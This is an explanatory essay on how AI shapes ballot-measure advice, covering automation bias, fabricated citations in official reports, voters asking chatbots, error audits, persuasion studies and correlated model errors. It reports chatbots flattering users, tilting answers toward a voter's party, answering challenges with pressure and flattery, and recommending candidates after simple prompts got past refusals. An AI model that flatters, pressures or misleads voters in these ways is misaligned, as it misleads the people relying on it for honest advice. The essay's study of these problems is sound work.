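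Suppose the AI is right on 95% of ordinary measures and 45% of surprising ones, and a fifth of measures are surprising. It is then right 85% of the time overall. But if the adviser catches only 5% of its errors on the surprising measures, the adviser's endorsements on those measures are right about 47% of the time. A voter who has learned to trust the adviser on ordinary measures cannot tell whether a given measure is ordinary or surprising.

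### How much advisers already use AI

Many of the people voters rely on to judge a measure already use AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff. Of these, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with the shares for experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least once a day, most often for background research on policy.

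AI use has also grown quickly in state legislatures. According to Pluribus News (2025), the share of legislative staff who use AI in their work rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, and most states had no official policy on it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll said they used AI. Kansas does not restrict its lawmakers' use of chatbots, and the public radio station KMUW (2026) describes one who said, during a committee discussion of AI, that it had helped write his remarks.

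The largest of these surveys to cover civil servants is reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026). It covered 3,362 public-sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Of these, 68% had used generative AI at work, and more than half of the users had it write or review reports. In the EU countries, 65% used it but only 19% said their organisation had adopted it, so much of this use happens without the employer's involvement. The respondents came from a paid online panel and probably like technology more than their colleagues do.

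Consultancies, which write many of the reports that governments and campaigns cite, have gone further in adopting AI. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* cites a 2026 survey by the British consultants' trade association in which 76% of firms used AI for research and information gathering.

People can use AI without relying on its judgement, as a press secretary does when asking a chatbot for a list of local television stations. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a post on his own blog, Decker argues that members of Congress have adopted AI widely without any change in the bills they propose. If he is right, members are mostly using it to write up positions they already held, and the effect on q may be small so far.

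The loss of people who can check AI analysis may matter more. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026), a congressional office that asks a chatbot to turn a policy idea into statutory text largely skips the exchange with expert drafters, who know the law and would have asked what the policy meant.

Congress's rules offer little protection. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that House guidance lets a chatbot help write a bill but not finalise it. Most staff told the reporters they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline for breaking them. That summer, one office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained the chatbot's time stamp. Whoever pasted it in evidently hadn't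 read the first line or checked the rest. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, by contrast, has a written policy and holds unannounced spot checks.

### Whether professionals catch the AI's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Few experiments involve policy advisers, so the best evidence comes from other professions.

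In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The study's counts are enough to calculate a, d and f. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. Their final answer was right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong (d = 0.34), and wrong in 67 of the 644 where the AI was right (f = 0.10). In 61 of those 67, they had kept a wrong answer of their own.

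All 31 catches came from physicians who had the right answer before they saw the AI's. In the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, no physician reached the right one. This suggests that people rarely catch an AI's error by inspecting its answer, and mostly catch it when they already know the right one. An adviser who can't work out what a reserve formula would do has no prior answer to compare with the AI's.

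The table compares the physicians with people in two other experiments. In the rows for these studies, f covers every case in which the AI was right and the person still ended up wrong.

| Who was checking | a | d | f | Accuracy with the AI (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, dermatology questions | 0.875 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.826 |
| People answering law-school admission questions, with the AI's explanation | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.11 | 0.725 |
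| Benefits caseworkers, hard questions, AI always right | 1.00 | – | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The law-school figures come from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Of the three cases, this is the only one where people and AI together beat the AI alone. The AI was right only 60% of the time, so there were many errors to catch. By the formula, with the same d and f and an AI that was right 95% of the time, these people would have scored 87%, eight points below the AI.

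In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the caseworker experiment with 125 people at Los Angeles nonprofits who help clients apply for food assistance. The researchers wrote the chatbot's suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with a nearly perfect chatbot got 76%. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds. But even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% for those working alone.

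Professionals don't accept AI advice uncritically. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. When the AI is accurate, rejecting correct advice is the more harmful tendency. At a = 0.95, a one-point rise in f, the rate of rejecting correct advice, lowers accuracy 19 times as much as a one-point rise in d, the rate of rejecting incorrect advice, raises it.

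People do worst when their intuition about the question is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw only an AI's answer agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from the result. But a technical ballot measure is closer to those questions than to the caseworkers' easy ones.

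Automation bias seems to be weaker when people have a stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed thirteen studies of this bias, nine of which found it. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about. The review suggests that those participants had no incentive to check, which fits the example of the union and its actuary.

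### Invented references in official reports

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for a report on the compliance rules of the country's welfare system, and published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and quoted words that a federal court judgment didn't contain. The Australian Financial Review reported academics' suspicions on 22 August, and three days later the Department of Finance raised the matter with Deloitte. The employment department published a revised version online in early October, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October.

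A minister or welfare group citing the report would have relied on the department, which had relied on Deloitte, which had relied partly on an AI system. The department paid for the report and published it without catching the errors, which an outside specialist in the subject found.

Other cases were similar. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report that attributed nonexistent studies to real researchers. The client was a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least 6 of its 67 academic citations were fabricated (George, 2026, *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*). By one count, 26 of 492 footnotes in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency were wrong. Raconteur reports that 16 of the 27 sources in a marketing report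 by EY Canada don't exist. That count comes from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software and so gains from such discoveries, though anyone can look up whether a source exists.

According to Route Fifty (2024), Alaska's education commissioner used generative AI in 2024 to produce citations for a draft resolution, and some of the sources were false. She noticed and sent the state board corrected citations, and the board adopted the resolution, but the corrected version still contained mistaken references. The whole process took a few weeks.

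Rudge told PQ Magazine, in *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*, that nobody could trust the Deloitte report's recommendations because its method was flawed, inexpert and at first undisclosed. That may go too far, since a conclusion can be right even when a footnote is false. But an invented reference is the easiest AI error to catch, because one search can expose it. If nobody did that search, it is unlikely that anyone tested the assumptions behind the analysis, where an outsider can't find a mistake just by looking up a source. There may also be other cases that nobody caught.

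The problem is probably worst on obscure subjects, such as a capital-gains threshold in a state reserve fund. George cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fabricated about one in five of its citations, and more often on specialised topics than on well-known ones.

### What an adviser can check without following the analysis

An adviser who can't follow an AI's analysis can still look at its past accuracy, as Goldman recommended for human experts. But that requires finding out whether its earlier answers were right, and talking to the AI is a poor way to do that. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right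 AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

Advisers get feedback on an AI's analysis of a ballot measure years later, if they get any. They could get it sooner by asking the AI to predict the effects of laws that other states have already passed. The results of those laws would have to be newer than the AI's training data, or it may just repeat that data. Chanda and colleagues took this precaution by testing their system on medical cases published after the underlying models were trained. Collecting enough past measures would be a lot of work for one union, but a university or a group like the League of Women Voters could do it once for everybody.

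Checking sources also helps, up to a point. In the physicians' study, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. But a wrong answer can come with a convincing citation. When the AI was wrong, 23 of 25 physicians who had been right at first kept their answer if they thought no citation supported the AI's, but only 8 of 23 did so if they thought at least one supported it. The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder anyway. Still, a citation check will catch invented sources but miss a real study that the AI has misapplied.

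Official advice tends to stop at this check. New Zealand Government guidance tells officials to evaluate the references and compare the output with trusted sources. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) goes a bit further by telling policymakers to treat output as unverified until they have checked it against the original sources and tested it with human expertise.

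An adviser can also ask which assumptions the conclusion depends on, though the evidence that this helps is indirect. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out. On the law-school questions, people who saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. This fits the research, because a reader can follow a short logical argument she might not have found herself.

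The questions suggested earlier for a citizens' panel, about how the fund would fare if capital-gains revenue fell further than assumed, would help the union assess the reserve formula, because a budget analyst can test the answers on a spreadsheet. A ten-page explanation of the simulations probably wouldn't help.

The adviser should do that testing outside the conversation. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose an investment for a fictitious clothing company. When they questioned its recommendation, it responded with more statistics supporting that choice, then apologies and flattery, and then a wider range of arguments. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may behave better, but asking an AI whether it is sure is still a weak test.

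The most demanding check is independent replication, in which someone works out the answer without seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely less when they have to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Deciding first isn't enough, because Chanda's physicians did so and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. But whenever they did catch an AI error, their own first answer had been correct. Replication also requires staff who can do the analysis, so under the CRAFT principles policymakers should keep the capacity to work without AI. Running the question through a second AI model takes much less work, though the two models may make the same errors.

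Unlike the other checks, disclosing AI use corrects what the voter believes about a, d and f without changing them. After the Newfoundland report, the Canadian government began requiring bidders for its contracts to disclose all intended uses of AI, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. A voter learns almost nothing from "we used AI", since most advisers could say it. A union would help her more by writing that its budget analyst had recalculated the fund's size in the last two recessions and that nobody had checked the simulations.

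There seems to be no good experiment yet on whether such disclosure improves decisions, and disclosure could do harm. If voters resemble the West Point study's participants, some will reject sound advice because AI helped produce it. An honest union could then lose influence to a rival that used the same tools and kept quiet, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. Someone would have to enforce that rule, as the House's unenforced guidance shows. Opposing campaigns might do some of the enforcing, because they have money at stake and would know from the disclosure which claims to check first.

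## Voters who ask a chatbot directly

A voter can also ask an AI system directly instead of relying on a union or newspaper. This shortens the chain of deference, but it removes a person who might have caught an error.

Before California's 2026 primary, Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude gave her voter guides and described each race. When she wanted to stop a Republican running for mayor, it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

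### What voters used chatbots for

Most of the voters whom reporters interviewed wanted help with long ballots or races they knew little about. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates best matched his values, and finished in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore asked for bullet points on each candidate and checked some of the links. He spent an hour on research that had taken him about 20 hours the last time he voted.

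NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes a retired city council employee in Wisconsin who had Google's Gemini make a table comparing two candidates for governor. A Nashville voter used chatbots for local races but not for House or Senate races. Some users told NPR that the decline of local news had left them with fewer places to look.

Surveys disagree about how many Americans used AI to help with the election. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40% wanted suggestions for how to vote, so only about 3% of all adults wanted voting advice. But the National Conference on Citizenship, with Carter Center researchers, found that 40% of Americans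 had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. Only about 22% had much trust in AI to give neutral information about candidates. Question wording probably explains much of the gap between the surveys, since some people may count reading the AI summary above their search results as using AI and others may not.

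These figures all date from before the vote. Researchers don't yet seem to have compared the choices of people who used chatbots with those of similar people who didn't. Simply comparing all users with all non-users would mislead, because in Pew's survey people under 50 were almost three times as likely as older people to use chatbots for election information.

### Asking for a recommendation

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies on election questions before the midterms. Anthropic promised accurate and balanced answers, and OpenAI said it had designed ChatGPT not to manipulate users or hide relevant viewpoints. Google's policy focused on reliable information and preventing abuse. Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, published no policy, and Meta's didn't mention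 its chatbot.

NPR's reporters then posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent worried about the cost of living, and a conservative who opposed gun regulation. Five chatbots all refused to recommend candidates at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for, say, the most left-leaning candidates, every chatbot but Gemini produced a list.

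Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* describes a Yale University experiment in which about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly talked to one of four systems about their state's Senate race. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers sent questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the election. Some questions named one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the researchers repeated the test a week after the election, asking whom the user *should have* voted for.

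| Test | Request | How often a chatbot named a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | First request for a recommendation | None of five chatbots |
| NPR | List matching stated views, after two or three prompts | Four of five chatbots |
| Yale | Recommendation, user's views not given | Grok in 14% of conversations, the others rarely |
| Yale | Recommendation after the user shared views | ChatGPT in 79%, Claude in 40%, Grok and Gemini in between |
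| Princeton, before the election | Best candidate for one stated priority | ChatGPT in 2 of 576 answers |
| Princeton, after the election | The same, in the past tense | ChatGPT in 34 of 616 answers |

The most likely reason ChatGPT's two rates, 79% and 2 in 576, differ so much is that the Princeton team sent each question on its own, while Yale's participants could explain their views and keep talking. The two teams may also have counted different things as a recommendation. Either way, a chatbot's refusal at the start of a conversation doesn't reliably predict what it will tell the voter later.

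Some of ChatGPT's caution may also have been temporary. Before the election, 78% of its answers to the Princeton team's requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. A week after the election, none did. Someone who asks about a school bond in an off-year may therefore get a less careful answer than someone who asked about the Senate in October 2026.

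When the voter gives no views, the model has to supply its own. Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. OpenAI objected that Parikh had used its interface for programmers, with a prompt that demanded a choice, and that ChatGPT declines such requests. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced largely the same picks.

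### How often the answers are wrong

Estimates of chatbots' error rates on elections range from zero to about 40%. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A later Forum AI study of eight models put the figure at almost 40%, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave a deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania that was a week too late.

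The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found far fewer errors. Its audit covered 151,872 answers from seven platforms about 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). NPR reports that 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error. Among answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three of these questions and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic said the researchers had collected some of the data through its programmers' interface, where some safeguards might not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the web version and found similar results.

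CyberScoop reports that the nonprofit States United found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in 2025 and none in follow-up tests in three states in 2026.

These studies used different questions and different definitions of error. Length alone can greatly change the share of answers that contain an error. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. Such an answer could still be a good guide to a vote, unless the wrong claim is the one that matters to the voter. The audits mostly covered candidates and voting rules, so they provide little evidence of how well chatbots explain what a ballot measure would do.

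### Knowledge, interests and checking

A chatbot's answer about a measure depends on what others have written about it. A statewide proposition in California comes with a legal text, an official analysis and printed arguments, so a chatbot that reads them can describe even an obscure proposition. A county measure may come with little except what one campaign has posted. NPR reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, warns that an answer may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

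Something like this seems to have happened in Japan. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) described 36,300 invented voters to five models during the country's 2026 general election and asked for voting advice. All five models recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although there were other left-wing parties. Stanford APARC attributes this to the information the models could access.

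A chatbot seems to have an advantage over a union or a party in matching the voter's interests. A union has its own goals, and the voter must guess how far they overlap with hers. A chatbot can work from the goals she gives it, and Miyazaki and Hall found that it does. Changing a voter's policy stance moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing traits such as sex or region moved them by at most 7 points. In the simplified model of advice, it looks as if s is close to 1.

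But the chatbot's advice is based only on the goals she mentions. In the earlier example, a tax would help healthcare funding and harm the state budget. A voter who cares more about the budget should vote no, but if she tells the chatbot only about healthcare, it will recommend voting yes.

Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* found a subtler version of this problem. Claude gave its reporter plenty of useful information about a Californian campaign finance measure but summarised the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. The reporter's view is also a judgement, and both descriptions may be accurate. But a voter who worries about wealthy donors might read Claude's summary and not realise that the measure was relevant to that worry.

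The developer's interests can also matter, since a company might have a stake in a measure that taxes large fortunes or regulates AI. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that developers don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. A voter who recognises a union's name on the ballot can allow for what the union wants, but she has no comparable way to adjust for a chatbot.

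Checking is the weakest of the three. When a union publishes an endorsement, its opponents can read it and attack it. Usually only the voter sees a chatbot's answer, and her neighbour may get a different one. To find out what ChatGPT was telling people, the Princeton team had to persuade them to install a browser extension. Audits like this can estimate how often chatbots are wrong and embarrass a developer into fixing a fault, but they can't correct an answer a voter has already used.

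### Advice that follows the voter's leaning

A chatbot that adapts to voters' goals may also adapt to their opinions. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, told NPR that it was "just kind of a people pleaser" and spoke well of whatever he leaned towards. Batista worries that voters like him come away more confident without having learned more.

The Princeton audit measured part of this effect by sending ChatGPT each question four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. When the researchers compared answers with and without memory, switching it on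 moved 19% of them towards the user's side by a point or more, and 14% away from it by as much.

The tilt was slight, and after the election it was slightly smaller and no longer statistically clear. These results are preliminary, and they leave out what a person reveals during the conversation, for example by opening with the remark that a tax sounds like a bad idea. Yale's results suggest that this matters much more than the chatbot's memory settings.

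When a chatbot flatters a voter, its agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a voter is 60% sure that a measure is good, and a chatbot that she believes is right 80% of the time agrees with her. If its answer didn't depend on her leaning, she should be about 86% sure. If it always repeats her leaning, she should still be 60% sure. If it repeats her leaning half the time and answers independently the other half, she should be about 69% sure.

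Batista advises people to hide their preferences and use a private browsing mode. David Rand of Cornell, who studies AI and persuasion, gives his chatbot standing instructions to tell him what is accurate instead of what he wants to hear. Rand also suggests comparing several chatbots' answers. Batista thinks this is better than asking the same model twice, though he hasn't seen evidence that it works. If a voter hides her preferences, the chatbot can't match the measure to her goals, but she can ask neutral questions about what the measure would do and who would pay, and then do the matching herself.

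### Conversations designed to persuade

Researchers have also told chatbots to change people's minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 paper, reports four randomised experiments in which people exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for one side. Three were about national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the fourth was about a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations shifted opinions in all four, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

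Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that in the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris changed the vote of one participant in 21, and a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump changed the vote of one in 35. Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* reports that the Harris chatbot's effect on potential Trump voters was about four times that of a typical advertisement. A separate Oxford-led study, in which about 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about some 700 topics, found similar results. Arguments that sounded factual persuaded people best, even though they were often inaccurate.

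If 3% of voters asked a chatbot for suggestions and chatbots switched one in 21 of them to the same side, about 0.15% of votes would change and the gap between yes and no would shift by 0.3 points. That is half of Proposition 5's gap the morning after the election. If 40% of voters asked, the gap would shift by 3.8 points, enough to reverse the result on Proposition 42.

This calculation overstates the present danger, because the chatbots in the experiments had instructions to persuade and the ones voters normally use don't. Study participants are also more likely to read the messages than people at home, who can close the chat. The danger would grow if campaigns offered their own chatbots, as researchers and AI companies already expect, or if many people used one model with a consistent political leaning.

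### Chatbots that explain ballot measures

The best evidence that chatbots can help voters comes from a trial on California's November 2024 propositions. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 voters and asked each of them questions about one of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult the official voter guide, and the rest could use BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide.

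The groups did equally well on basic questions, which the guide answered in its first page or two. On questions that required reading further, the BallotBot group got 89% right, compared with 76% for the guide group, and answered about 10% faster. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. That seems to contradict Batista's worry about confidence, but it may only be because they gave fewer wrong answers, since their share of wrong answers and their share of highly certain wrong answers were lower by almost the same number of points.

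A week later, without the chatbot or the guide, the two groups scored the same. I think this matters less than it appears to, because Californians with postal ballots can consult a chatbot while they fill them in. A bigger limitation is that the quiz tested whether people could find facts in the guide. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, and they didn't test whether votes matched voters' own goals.

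A Stanford team came closer to that test with a chatbot that used information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. The team reports in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* that, among 2,474 voters in California and Texas, those who used the chatbot were better at choosing candidates who matched their policy preferences than those who used their usual sources. The trial was about choosing candidates, and Ballotpedia's director of technology is on the team, so an independent repeat with ballot measures would be valuable.

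BallotBot and the Stanford guide both used sources that someone had already checked, but a general chatbot searching the web may not. For this reason, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would prefer election tools to use a verified database. But he told the New York Times, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office.

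Without a chatbot, some voters would be choosing almost at random. People with no union, no party and no politically minded friends have few cues to follow, and on Proposition 5 even well-connected voters had almost none. A chatbot will explain a measure in plain words, at any hour and as often as a voter asks, and she doesn't have to admit to anyone that she doesn't know what a recall is. In Ash and colleagues' trial, people who knew little beforehand asked for about 14% less money to answer another question if they had used BallotBot and seen their score, which suggests that the chatbot had made learning feel easier.

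A voter also doesn't have to choose between a chatbot and traditional cues. Claude's first useful answer to Mia Taylor was a set of links to groups she might trust. A voter can also ask who paid for the campaign against a measure and then open the source. That gives her the cue that served California's drivers so well in 1988, and it is easier to check than a prediction about the measure's effects.

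## Rival advisers who consult the same AI models

A voter who doubts her union's AI-assisted analysis of a tax measure can listen to the other side. If the union wants the measure to pass and the taxpayers' association wants it to fail, each has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case and publicise them.

Opponents also help the voter when they agree. Suppose the union and the association both accept that the tax would raise about $10 billion. The union would gain by overstating the figure and the association by understating it, so self-interest doesn't explain their agreement, which removes most of the doubt about whether they are misleading her on purpose. If they worked out the figure separately, their agreement is also good evidence that it is correct, because separate analyses seldom make the same mistake.

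The danger with rival advisers who consult the same AI models is that both may be sincere and wrong. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, by contrast, the competing experts knew the truth and one of them always had a reason to lie.

Suppose the union and the association both ask AI models how long the AI-designed reserve fund would last in a recession, and both get an answer of three years when the right answer is one. The union campaigns for the measure because it would protect hospitals, and the association campaigns against it because taxpayers would get smaller rebates. The voter hears a fierce argument over a real disagreement about values. But nobody disputes the three-year figure, so she may conclude that it has withstood scrutiny from both sides.

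### What a shared source does to agreement

Errors are correlated when several sources tend to make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation, r, is 0 if one source's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if the two always make errors together.

The table shows what happens to the voter's two protections when two rival analysts are each right 80% of the time about whether a measure would do what its sponsors promise.

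| Error correlation (r) | When one analyst is wrong, chance that the other is right | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.77 | 18% | 93% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 80% |

At r = 0.77, a rival is right in only about one in five of the cases where the other side is wrong, so it can expose few mistakes. The voter also hears the rivals agree much more often, but their agreement is now only two points more reliable than either analyst alone. Shared errors could be unusually persuasive, since Swiss political elites influenced referendums most when they united across party lines.

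### Counting independent sources

The same problem arises with more than two sources. Suppose n forecasters estimate a tax's revenue, and each misses the true figure by a random amount with variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average forecast is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

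m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three sources count as about 1.2 independent ones at r = 0.77 and about 2.1 at r = 0.2. Adding sources soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Even a thousand sources count as only 1.3 at r = 0.77 and almost five at r = 0.2. Survey researchers have long used the formula, which they usually credit to the statistician Leslie Kish, because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten people on one street tells them less than interviewing ten people across a city.

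The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It also ignores any bias they all share. If every model overestimates revenue by $2 billion, the average will also be $2 billion too high, even if their remaining errors are independent.

### The jury theorem when jurors copy

The effective number describes the spread of an average, but voters often want to know whether the majority of their advisers is right. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem addresses this question. If each juror is right more than half the time and they judge independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as jurors are added. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of nine, 90%. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem also assumes that the jurors are equally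 competent and that each picks exactly one of two options.

Advisers who consult AI break the independence assumption much as jurors who copy an opinion leader do. Suppose a very large number of advisers are each right 70% of the time on their own, and an AI model is right 85% of the time. Each adviser takes the AI's answer with probability w and otherwise works alone. When the AI is wrong, the share of advisers with the right answer is 0.7(1 − w), which is a majority only if w is below about 29%. The majority is almost always right if advisers copy less often than that, but if they copy more often, it repeats every mistake the AI makes and is right 85% of the time.

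At w = 30%, the correlation between two advisers' errors is only about 0.06. Under the formula, the crowd would be equivalent to about 17 independent sources, yet its majority does no better than the AI alone. So a low average correlation can hide a serious problem if all the copying is from one source.

Adding more AI systems has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each system's answer as depending partly on random noise that affects all the systems and partly on noise of its own. A majority vote cancels the private noise but not the shared noise. Under these assumptions, the error rate can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) no matter how many systems vote, where α is each system's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two systems, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 70% and ρ is 0.77, the limit is about 27.5%, only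 slightly below one system's error rate of 30%.

Voters may be able to spot some copying from a lack of disagreement. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent from it about 61% of the time. If twenty groups never disagree about what measures would do, they may share a source, although they may also have had easy questions. Most voters probably won't allow for shared sources. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent.

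### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

All this matters only if models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

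When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Random picking is a weak comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also converge on them. But models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

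Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who compete for staff. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but competition between employers did little to correct any mistakes that their models shared.

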